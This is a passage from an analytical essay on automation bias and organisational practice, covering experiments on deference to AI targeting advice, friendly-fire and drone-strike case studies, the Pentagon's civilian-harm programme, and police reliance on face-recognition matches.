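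A humanlike robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine. In the online simulation, participants reversed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent of those with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. The small difference makes the result more relevant to operators, who are much more likely to see a label on a screen than a talking robot.

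Participants were more reluctant to abandon a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, and they reversed wrong first answers more readily than right ones, so they did not defer blindly to the machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to make participants face a grave decision while unsure of what they had seen, and stress that it was not meant to model real military targeting.

### Why the results are so far apart

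The cadets' 3.9 percent and the 58.3 percent in the drone simulation measure different things. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed with the participant. The 3.9 percent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including many in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that soldiers hardly ever defer to machines while civilians usually do.

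The results are more comparable if one counts only the wrong advice that contradicted a participant, which happens only when their first answer was right. If both groups did as well in the easier test rounds as in practice, the public gave in to roughly 35 percent of such advice and the cadets to roughly 10 percent. The public's rate is then much closer to the drone results, although a large gap remains.

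The evidence available to participants probably explains much of the remaining gap. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could compare the picture with a guide. In the drone simulation, the symbol had already disappeared, so they had only their memory to check. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

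Given those beliefs, it was reasonable to follow the robot. The participants were wrong to think that its advice was based on any information, but they had little chance to discover their mistake because they never learned whether their decisions had been right. An operator who sees only a label and a score is in a similar position.

### Experiments with serving personnel

*Black Box Warfare*, published online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, points in the opposite direction. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Participants were less averse when the tool explained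 its recommendations.

A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, wrote that the experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. The preference for human analysts shrank when participants could see the source data. The commenter added that men, political conservatives and people with vengeful feelings towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, approval depended partly on factors unrelated to the evidence about the target.

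A preference for human analysts is a mistake only if the software is at least as reliable as they are. If participants thought the AI slightly less reliable, they also had good reason to be warier of it when more civilians were at risk. More civilians at risk means greater harm from a wrong strike, F, which raises the decision threshold. A trusted analyst's recommendation might meet the higher threshold when the same recommendation from the software did not.

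Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how much they would trust AI in a large war. In this conjoint experiment, the officers rated nine invented cases whose features varied at random, which let him estimate the effect of each feature. The features included the AI's purpose and precision, how much control humans kept, the number of civilian deaths and the regulations that applied.

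On a scale from 0 to 1, the officers' average trust was 0.70 for AI with the highest precision and 0.59 for AI with moderate precision. Trust was about 0.07 higher when the AI was used for collecting intelligence than when it was used for strikes. The officers also trusted AI more when humans kept some control and when international rules applied. Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically.

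Lushenko's survey, from October 2023, measured what officers said, not what they did. An officer can sincerely say that AI needs human control and still approve its suggestions without looking, as the once sceptical artillery targeter did with Maven. Lushenko also applies his results to strategic decisions, although the survey's scenario of an army using a new technology against an enemy may have made officers think of the battlefield.

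A project by the Australian Army Research Centre came closer to measuring behaviour by recording participants' choices in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. It found that people may not always consider a tool's data at all, although most researchers assume they do. An operator who never looks at the advice could easily be counted as one who weighed it and disagreed.

### What makes people rely on a machine

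People respond to what they hear about an adviser's reliability, but some respond more than others. In the nine-country survey, participants switched most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in training, they were more willing to follow an AI than a human. Describing an algorithm as well tested made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general.

Seeing a machine be right nearly every time can be more dangerous than being told that it will be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. More accurate software can still let fewer errors through. If its error rate falls from 10 to 2 percent, and the operator, who now expects it to be right, catches a tenth of the errors instead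 of half, the number that get through falls from 5 to 1.8 per 100 recommendations. But the operator would be a much weaker safeguard, and would miss nine in ten errors if the error rate rose again in a new theatre of war.

Confidence in one's first answer protects against wrong advice if it is justified. In the laboratory simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had initially been 66 percent confident on average, compared with 49 percent for those who changed it. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, while those who got none right switched more than 25 percent of the time. Those with perfect scores were also more careful about which AI they followed.

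The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who received AI advice switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the researchers cannot say how much of the increase came from time pressure.

The evidence on workload is older and clearer. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system that sometimes failed. People who also had to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel missed many failures when the automation was otherwise consistent, while people who only monitored the system caught nearly all of them. Wood and Rebera similarly treat human judgment as a finite resource, so an operator who has made hundreds of easy approvals may have little left for a doubtful case.

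Explanations can increase reliance without improving it. The Israeli personnel became less averse to the tool when it provided explanations, and the abstract also reports more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

An operator probably benefits more from evidence they can check themselves. In an example from Wood and Rebera, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. The reviewer can catch the mistake without knowing why the software made it. This works for a weapon, which the reviewer can look for, but not for a claim that the man belongs to an armed group.

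### From the laboratory to combat and patrol

Participants in both the aircraft and the drone experiments had to give their own answer before they heard the machine's. Operators of targeting software usually see the software's label first and may never form an independent opinion. People tend to defend an answer they have already given, so the aircraft experiment may well underestimate how often operators accept a wrong label.

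The machines in these experiments were also wrong about half the time, and each participant used them for only 10 or 12 rounds. A fielded system may be right for weeks before it makes a serious mistake. Research on consistently accurate automation suggests that this would make operators less watchful. But operators who see their system fail, or hear about a failure from another unit, may come to distrust it, which participants who never learned the results had no chance to do.

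In real danger, fear of killing civilians might make an operator check more carefully, as the Israeli results suggest, while fear for the crew might make the same operator accept any warning of an attack. Participants in an experiment also know that researchers are watching. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli personnel would have behaved differently if they had not been watched.

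A police officer on patrol may be better able than a targeting analyst to check a machine's advice. An officer who receives a face-recognition alert can often compare the photograph with the person and ask questions, so the task is more like the easier aircraft rounds than the drone simulation. But the officer may approach the person already expecting a match, and only experiments with police officers can show how strongly that expectation affects their judgment.

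The experiments are therefore more useful for showing what increases or reduces reliance than for predicting an error rate. Operators at war, like participants in a laboratory, plausibly defer more when they are unsure and less when they have independent evidence to look at. But the experiments give no good reason to expect that operators will follow a particular share of wrong recommendations, such as 8 or 60 percent.

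The experiments also do not reproduce the organisation around the operator. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision-support systems affect people's responses to a recommendation from how the systems affect the scale and speed of attacks. The experiments examine the first effect but provide little evidence about the second, since nobody demanded more targets from the participants or told them that a quick look was enough.

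Israeli personnel distrusted AI recommendations in an experiment, but intelligence officers in the same country's army described approving Lavender's targets after only a brief check. This may be because the participants in the experiment could act on their doubts, while the officers described pressure for more targets. Kahn and colleagues accept that if standard procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault rather than a bias in the operator. An operator who distrusts the software may still approve its targets if the unit expects it.

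## How a unit's working practice departs from the written rule

New operators learn much of their job from experienced colleagues. If those colleagues approve targets after a quick look and nothing seems to go wrong, a newcomer will probably do the same, whatever the manual requires. A unit's working practice, meaning what its members actually do, determines how operators handle many cases that the written rules leave open and some that the rules cover.

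In the best-studied military example, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on April 14, 1994, killing all 26 people on board. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook blames practical drift, which he defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Snook was an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, and had himself been a victim of friendly fire.

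### Practical drift step by step

In Snook's account, planners first write rules for a system whose parts must coordinate closely, but on most days those parts hardly interact. A helicopter crew and a fighter crew may share a zone for months without meeting, and following the rules that keep them apart starts to seem like wasted effort.

Each unit then begins to do what suits its own task. It drops a radio call or skips a handover, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut saves time every day. People rotate out, and their replacements learn the shortcut as the normal procedure. When the units eventually depend on each other, each follows its own version of the rules while assuming that the others follow the written one.

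Years without an accident are weak evidence that a shortcut is safe. Suppose the shortcut causes an accident only when two units meet in an unusual way, which happens on one day in 1,000. A unit that flies every day has about a one in three chance of getting through three years without an accident. By then, few people may remember why the rule existed.

### The helicopters that slipped out of the rules

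After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies closed the airspace over northern Iraq to Iraqi aircraft to protect Kurdish refugees. The crew of an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, directed the traffic. Fighters had to search the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. Arriving crews had to switch to the zone's radio frequency and identification friend or foe (IFF) code, and one AWACS controller was supposed to hand them over to another. A fighter pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to the officer on the AWACS who oversaw combat operations and could stop an attack. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes the rules of engagement as deliberately conservative, to slow down any confrontation.

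The Army's helicopters gradually stopped following this arrangement. They flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that officials let them enter before the fighters had searched it, but nobody told the fighter pilots. Since the helicopters usually stayed near the boundary and soon left, AWACS crews did not bother to hand them over. The helicopters also lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios, so they stayed on the frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone. The operation's commander had thought this was a safety measure. Yet the fighters' orders did not include Black Hawks in the list of aircraft for which pilots should switch off the anti-jamming mode. The helicopter pilots also did not know that the zone had its own IFF code.

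Most of these departures made sense to the people who made them, but together they meant that a fighter pilot could meet helicopters he did not expect and could not reach by radio. Leveson and colleagues recount testimony that helicopter pilots had already complained in October 1993 about fighters locking radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but the new radios came only after the accident.

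### April 14, 1994

The AWACS crew was working together for the first time that day. It had done one simulator session instead of the required two, and that session used out-of-date maps and rules and did not mention Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. The operation's leaders knew that training at home lagged behind local practice, so they sent experienced staff to help new crews. One of these staff was taking a break in the galley, while another read a book and took a nap.

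The helicopters landed at Zakhu and then left for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The crews gave a controller the code name of their destination, but he did not look it up and assumed they would stay near the boundary. When the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar returns faded and the "H" that marked them as helicopters disappeared from the screens. Another officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about the lost symbol, but the arrow was preset to disappear after 60 seconds and the senior director did not respond in time.

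At his court-martial, the senior director explained that the crew had dropped the symbol because leaving it up might have shown commanders a false position. That worry was reasonable, but without the symbol, nobody looking at the screen had a reason to think of helicopters. A mark meaning "last seen here" would have been much more useful.

Two F-15s then arrived to search the zone and picked up slow, low-flying contacts that did not reply consistently to IFF queries. The lead pilot reported the contacts to the AWACS crew twice. The first time, a controller said there was nothing on his radar. The second time, a controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly.

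The pilots flew past to look, but too fast and too far away to make out the markings. Their training photographs showed Black Hawks from the ground and without the extra fuel tanks these two carried. The lead pilot decided the helicopters were Iraqi Hinds, a Russian-made type, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered, "Tally two." He later testified that he only meant he could see two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation and shot down one helicopter without waiting for the officer on the AWACS to approve the attack. The wingman shot down the other.

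### Was it drift or indiscipline?

Snook concludes that everyone behaved just as theory would predict, and that this was a "normal accident". The record supports this for the helicopters and the AWACS. He attributes the missed handover to a broken computer terminal that separated two controllers, but Leveson and colleagues reply that controllers normally skipped the handover even when they sat side by side. If so, a working terminal would not have saved the helicopters, and the record may support Snook's conclusion more strongly than his own account does.

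The attack itself fits the theory less well. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes an incident a week earlier in which F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. The operation's air staff then reminded fighter pilots orally that they had to report to the officer on the AWACS. Officials also told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had intensified and that the helicopters posed no threat that required haste. F-16s were due in the zone soon, and their pilots might have got the credit for the kill.

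A pilot who skips a report that his superiors have just reminded him to make is doing more than following an old shortcut. But a representative of the official accident board said that such reports "may not have been common practice", and a single reminder probably does little against a habit that everybody shares. The fairest reading is that drift brought the helicopters and the fighters together without either being aware of the other, and that poor discipline, which commanders already knew about, removed the last chance to find out.

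### What a crew expects to see: Uruzgan, 2010

People may rely on a shared expectation where evidence is missing, even when they have hours to look. On February 21, 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada was watching three vehicles carrying about 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. US special forces and Afghan soldiers were fighting insurgents several miles away, near the village of Khod. According to CTV News, commanders judged that the vehicles carried reinforcements for the insurgents.

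David Cloud's *Anatomy of an Afghan War Tragedy* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) reconstructs the morning from the crew's radio transcripts. When the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. It was almost no evidence of that, because Afghan villagers are about as likely to pray at dawn as insurgents are. The crew also searched hard for rifles, which a civilian convoy in that province might well carry too.

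Analysts in Florida, watching the same video, reported children. The crew doubted it, and later messages referred instead to a single "adolescent". Somebody remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Nobody needed to lie for the report to change. Each restatement moved it slightly closer to what people already believed, and it lost the word "children", which might have stopped the attack.

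The vehicles had also turned away from the soldiers. This should have counted strongly against the idea that they were reinforcements, but Stars and Stripes reports that the special forces took it for an attempt to flank them. If soldiers interpret both an approach and a retreat as signs of reinforcements, they can no longer use the vehicles' movements to check whether they are right.

The ground commander let the situation develop even though a gunship overhead was running out of fuel at 05:31 and could stay only about five more minutes without a mission, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. Helicopters attacked the convoy later that morning. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or which way they were heading, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The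 drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" contrary information, and the command posts above the commander had failed to give him evidence that the vehicles were not a threat.

A commander can hear a one-sided case even when everyone in the chain passes on most of what they hear. Suppose, for illustration, that information passes through four people, each of whom passes on 95 percent of the signs of hostility but only 80 percent of the doubts. About 81 percent of the signs of hostility then reach the commander, but only 41 percent of the doubts.

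AP's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* reports 23 dead and 12 wounded, while Cloud later cited an American count of 15 or 16 dead. According to AP, General McChrystal reprimanded four officers. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that six officers were punished, probably because its count includes milder measures.

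### How a habit passes from one crew to the next

AWACS crews served in the region for about 30 days at a time, so local practice had to pass by word of mouth. Shift handovers on any console work similarly. An outgoing operator who says that the amber warnings never mean anything changes the next operator's decision threshold without changing a setting, so inspectors will find no record of it.

Local briefings simplify the rules, and a shortened rule usually loses the exceptions that an operator in doubt needs. The accident report on the Black Hawks found that briefings and pilots' own understanding had simplified the rules of engagement. Some pilots no longer knew that they had to consider whether an unknown aircraft was in distress or was carrying a defector who needed safe conduct.

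Operators also watch what their commander cares about. If the commander asks each morning how many targets the cell produced, and never how many it rejected, they will conclude that producing targets matters more. Intelligence officers in Gaza described pressure of this kind. A count of approved targets is easy to report, but an analyst who removes a target after finding a school next door only lowers the count. The rivalry over Iraq had a similar effect on a smaller scale, since a pilot could win praise for a kill but was unlikely to win it for a careful second pass.

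### Blame for acting and for failing to act

The tendency to judge harmful action more harshly than harmful inaction extends well beyond vaccines. Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman pooled 21 samples in a 2022 meta-analysis and found an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The true average could plausibly be from 0.14 to 0.77, and there were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily. By itself, this tendency should make an operator in doubt hold fire.

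Military life can reverse the usual tendency to judge doing harm more harshly than allowing it. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found in 1996 that people distinguish less between the two when the person being judged had a responsibility to the victim. A sailor at an air-defence console is there to protect the ship, so colleagues may see failing to fire as failing at the job.

A recent failure can also change which choice people expect to bring more regret. In experiments that Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues published in 2002, participants imagined football coaches who lost a match. They normally expected a coach who had changed the team to feel more regret than one who had changed nothing. If the team had already lost its previous match, they expected more regret from the coach who had changed nothing.

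The captain of the Stark lost his career for acting too late. A year later, the captain of the Vincennes kept his command after firing on the airliner, and he later received the Legion of Merit for his service in that command. Fogarty's finding that he had acted within the rules may justify the difference, but an officer who compared the two careers would not have learned to wait.

Who suffers from the mistake probably also matters, because a unit knows the names of its own dead but may never hear of the family in a house it bombed. None of these experiments measured operators in combat, so the strength of the reversal is unknown. In a new unit, whom the commander last punished, and for what, may predict the operator default better than the written rules do.

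### The nearest human, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its builders' reputation.

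The Patriot tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand in 2003 fits this description well, because most of what went wrong happened before his order. The Black Hawk case fits less well. Investigators identified more than 130 mistakes, and commands investigated 14 officers. They tried only the AWACS senior director, who had not fired, and the court acquitted him. The two pilots who fired received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force later barred them from flying duties for three years.

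Nobody took the blame for the American strike in Kabul on August 29, 2021. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the Americans expected another attack. They had a report of a white Toyota Corolla, and when an aid worker drove one around the city, they mistook his errands for preparations for an attack and his water containers for explosives. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous".

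Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and called it an honest mistake. He found confirmation bias and poor communication but no violation of law. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. In December 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted the recommendations of two senior commanders, neither of whom had proposed punishing anyone.

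It may well have been unfair to single out one analyst. But if a strike is a failure of the whole system, somebody is in charge of that system, and command responsibility is meant to hold that person accountable. Criminal command responsibility rarely covers honest mistakes, but the wider military principle does. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do.

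That principle applies especially well to practical drift. Over Iraq, the helicopters and the fighters had separate chains of command that joined only near the top, so only a senior commander had the authority to make their practices compatible. The task force commander received a letter of admonition and moved to a post without a command. There had been warnings, although drift can be hard to see from above because the practice works until something goes wrong. The helicopter pilots had complained, and there had been so many close calls that the fliers held a safety meeting about them a week before the accident.

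Punishment also makes it harder to learn what happened. An Air Force safety investigation promises its witnesses confidentiality. After the Black Hawks were shot down, the Secretary of Defense replaced the safety investigation with an accident investigation, which makes more of its evidence public. Leveson and colleagues note that the pilots' explanations changed significantly within a week, by which time the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The families had a right to a public account, but future crews needed to learn from the pilots' first explanations.

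### The civilian-harm programme

The Kabul strike did lead to reform. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent, investigate and respond to civilian harm. It created a centre of expertise, placed specialists at commands around the world and began building a shared database of incidents. Said had recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing view of a target, and in 2023 the Army restarted a school for such teams.

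The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the plan in a report dated May 13. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. That month, officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. Specialists left or moved to other work. The steering committee had met seven times, but as of September 2025 it had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped funding the red-team instructors and the database, which was due to enter use on October 1, 2025.

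Before the cuts, the programme was already slow to hire, and the committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions. Even then, it identified some of the offices only in vague terms such as "combatant commands".

The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. Just Security goes further, saying the Pentagon is violating the law. According to The Intercept (2026), a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that understates the damage. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reports that the department's policy chief replied that the centre still operates with full-time staff, and that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress some of the disruption came from restructuring.

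Hegseth polled the top commanders in 2025, and all of them opposed the cuts to civilian protection specialists, according to *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026). *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reports that staff fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. A proposal would bring the number back to about 70, but Hegseth had not approved it by the end of August.

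A defence official has claimed that the Maven software offers a "better layer of protection", according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. Software may well help to spot civilians before a strike, but neither the software nor its operators can learn from a mistaken strike that nobody has investigated.

### What operators cannot learn without feedback

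Suppose a targeting cell approves 200 strikes, and 20 of them hit the wrong people. If investigators find 15 of the mistakes, the cell can see that at least 7.5 percent of its approvals were wrong and can look for what the 15 had in common. If only two are discovered, perhaps by a journalist, the apparent error rate is 1 percent and the quick check seems to work. New operators then learn the quick check from colleagues who believe it works.

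Wrongly holding fire is harder to overlook than wrongly firing, because an enemy may then attack the crew's own side, and everybody hears about it. Operators who learn mostly from such cases will tend to lower their threshold for firing over time, even if nobody orders them to. In May 2026 the top US commander in the war with Iran said that his forces could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept points out that the abandoned database could have helped them do so.

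Most American commands have not carried out strikes recently, so they have few mistakes of their own to learn from. The DoD Office of Inspector General wrote that they need common standards for positive identification and shared training on cognitive bias. It also questioned whether the department had properly carried out an action to standardise the words its members use for levels of certainty. Without common standards, the crew of the invented warship would have to work out for itself what "positive identification" means, even if another ship had already learned this from a mistake.

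### The case for local discretion

Operators should not simply follow the manual. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an introduction to research on safety, observes that procedures for complex work are always incomplete and that people on the spot must sometimes depart from them. Stanislav Petrov was supposed to rely on his computer's readouts, and he was right not to. At Ganjgal, a command post that was too cautious about authorising fire left men without support.

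Armies have built discretion into their doctrine. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it, because they can see what is happening and may lose radio contact. If soldiers waited for a rule to cover each case, they would probably lose to an enemy that used its own judgment.

But mission command also depends on shared understanding, which was missing over Iraq. The Army had good reasons to fly its helicopters early, since their missions changed from day to day and couldn't wait for the Air Force's schedule. A unit can usually change how it does its own work without endangering anyone else. But departing from a rule that other units rely on, such as which IFF code to use or who enters a zone first, can be dangerous because those units will keep acting as if the rule still held. Within 24 hours of the accident, commanders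 began adding the helicopters' flight times to the daily orders that fighter pilots read. The helicopter crews could keep their flexibility as long as the fighter pilots knew they were there.

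## How police officers act on face matches and automated alerts

Police forces that use face recognition usually tell officers that a match is only a lead and that they need other evidence before making an arrest. The forces rarely specify what evidence, or how much, so officers who have little besides a match tend to follow habit or do what their colleagues do.

### How a search differs from an alert

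Face-recognition software converts a photograph of a face into numbers, compares them with the numbers for faces on file, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Police use the scores in two ways.

A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect can search a database of mug shots. The software can return a ranked list of the people who look most like the suspect even when the suspect isn't in the database. Suppose the suspect is in the database in half of all searches, and the software ranks him first in 80 percent of those. The top name is then right in 40 searches out of 100 and belongs to an innocent person who looks like him in the other 60.

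In live face recognition, cameras scan people as they walk past, and software compares their faces with a watchlist. Officers get an alert only if a match score reaches a cut-off. They must then act before the person disappears into the crowd, while a detective with a ranked list of possible matches may have months to check it.

### Arrests on a match alone

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how a detective, after months without a suspect, ran a blurry image of one attacker through facial recognition software. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of the man's face. The software's manual called for a high-quality image. Under the city's policy, results are "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision."

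One of the names was Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection to the scene. Detectives showed his photograph and five others to the guard, who had a brain injury from the attack and said he remembered very little. The guard put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

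The detectives could claim to have followed the policy, since they had a match and a witness. But a witness adds little when the software has picked the suspect because he resembles the attacker. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post that putting such a suspect in a lineup can in effect trick a witness into choosing him. The witness is likely to make the same mistake as the software for the same reason, so the match and the identification together are much weaker evidence than they look.

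The newspaper identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of those departments weren't detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies. One police report called an unsupported face recognition result a "100% match".

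This counts departments rather than arrests, so it doesn't show how often officers skip the extra step. The 23 departments also kept unusually detailed records and may not be typical. An unsupported match can still be right. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four such cases. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use "common sense".

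His answer suggests how officers get around the rule without feeling that they are breaking it. An officer compares the two photographs, decides they show the same person, and counts that judgment as the corroboration. But most people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and the software has searched hundreds of thousands of people for those who look most like the suspect.

### The known wrongful arrests

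By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match. Prosecutors or courts dismissed every case. Basic police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of them before the arrest. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for robbery although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

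In one case, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau in a video from a Miami bank, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque of his own. A bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip, and officers did not check the time of the transaction or his account. A more accurate program would not have helped him, because the mistake was to treat identifying the man in the video as proof that he had committed the crime.

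Seven of the eight were Black. Federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. The most accurate programs now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. But even a program that was equally accurate for all races would draw its suspects from a database of people police had arrested before. Gatlin was in it because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

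The arrests have continued, and ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, now counts more than a dozen. One was in July 2025, when US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained. There may be many others, because when the newspaper investigated, only seven states explicitly required police to disclose their use of the technology. The complaint against Gatlin, for example, stated only that he "has been identified". Defence lawyers have no reason to question a face search if they don't know that one was made.

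### What Detroit agreed to

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan reviewed hundreds of possible matches from face recognition software and picked him. Policies recommend such a review, but the examiner made the same mistake as the software.

In June 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before they seek a warrant for someone the software has identified. The settlement also bars arrests based only on a match followed directly by a photo lineup, which is roughly what happened to Gatlin. It is much better than the usual policy because it specifies what does not count as corroboration, and Williams' lawyers can go back to court if the police ignore it. But it applies only to Detroit, and the Fargo warrant was issued a year later.

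Investigators can use face recognition well. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, federal agents followed up face matches with phone-location data and social media posts. The wider investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions.

### A presumption to intervene in London

London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live face recognition between 2016 and 2019. Fussey and Murray watched the last six from the control room and the street for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). Officers in the control room compared each alert with the watchlist photograph and decided "on the balance of probability" whether it was credible. If they decided it was, they radioed a description to colleagues outside, who were to find the person and check their identity.

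The researchers analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They stopped 22 of the people flagged in those 26 alerts and lost the other four in the crowd. The match was correct for eight of the people they stopped and wrong for the other 14.

"On the balance of probability" means more likely than not, so officers who met that standard should have been right in more than half of their stops, but they were right in 36 percent. They improved with experience. They accepted the first seven alerts they could act on, of which only one was correct, and first rejected one partway through the third of the six trials. Over the last four trials, eight of 17 stops were correct.

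Fussey and Murray call the pattern a presumption to intervene. To gain time, officers sometimes radioed a description while still deciding whether the match was credible. Each time, someone tried to stop the person, even if the control room later rejected the match. In the last trial, the team's own default was to intervene whenever officers in the control room disagreed.

### Why a second check didn't help

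In the last two trials, officers on the street carried phones that received the same alerts as the control room at the same moment. The force meant this partly as a second check. But the phones also displayed matches that scored below the cut-off, and the officers often did not wait for the control room.

Officers on the street never rejected a decision by the control room to stop someone, but they frequently overruled decisions not to. On at least five occasions in the final trial, they made the decisive choice. Two of the people involved were on the watchlist and three were not. One of the three was a 14-year-old in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the alert not credible.

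A second reviewer reduces wrong stops only if both reviewers have to agree. Suppose each accepts 40 percent of false matches, and they make their mistakes independently. Then 16 percent of false matches lead to a stop if both must accept the alert, compared with 64 percent if either can act alone. The London arrangement was close to letting either act alone, so the extra check probably increased the number of people wrongly stopped. It also served its purpose by catching somebody the control room would have let go.

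The briefings didn't help. All of them told officers that an alert alone was never enough, but one officer also told colleagues that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". In Stratford, officers also waited almost underneath the cameras, which made it easy to catch a person but left the control room only a few seconds to decide.

### What a higher cut-off would have done

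The cut-off in all six trials was a score of 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. Fussey and Murray list the score of each alert in the last four trials. None of the nine people whom officers wrongly stopped in those trials scored above 0.60. Six of the eight correct matches scored 0.61 or more. A cut-off of 0.61 would therefore have prevented all nine wrong stops but would also have missed two wanted people.

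A small change to the cut-off could have done more than the deliberation in the control room. However, the perfect cut-off is easy to pick in hindsight, and 17 stops are too few to show that it would work as well elsewhere.

A correct match also didn't always give officers a good reason to stop someone. One of the eight people was no longer wanted but was still on the watchlist, which was out of date.

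The technology also affected people who never triggered an alert. At the first trial in Romford, officers had discretion to question anyone whose avoidance of the cameras seemed suspicious. Only two of the eight arrests that day came directly from alerts. One man pulled his hood down over his face, so an officer photographed him with a phone and found that he was wanted for a serious offence. Another man, who was not on the watchlist, argued with officers after avoiding the camera and received a £90 fine for a public order offence.

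### London since the trials

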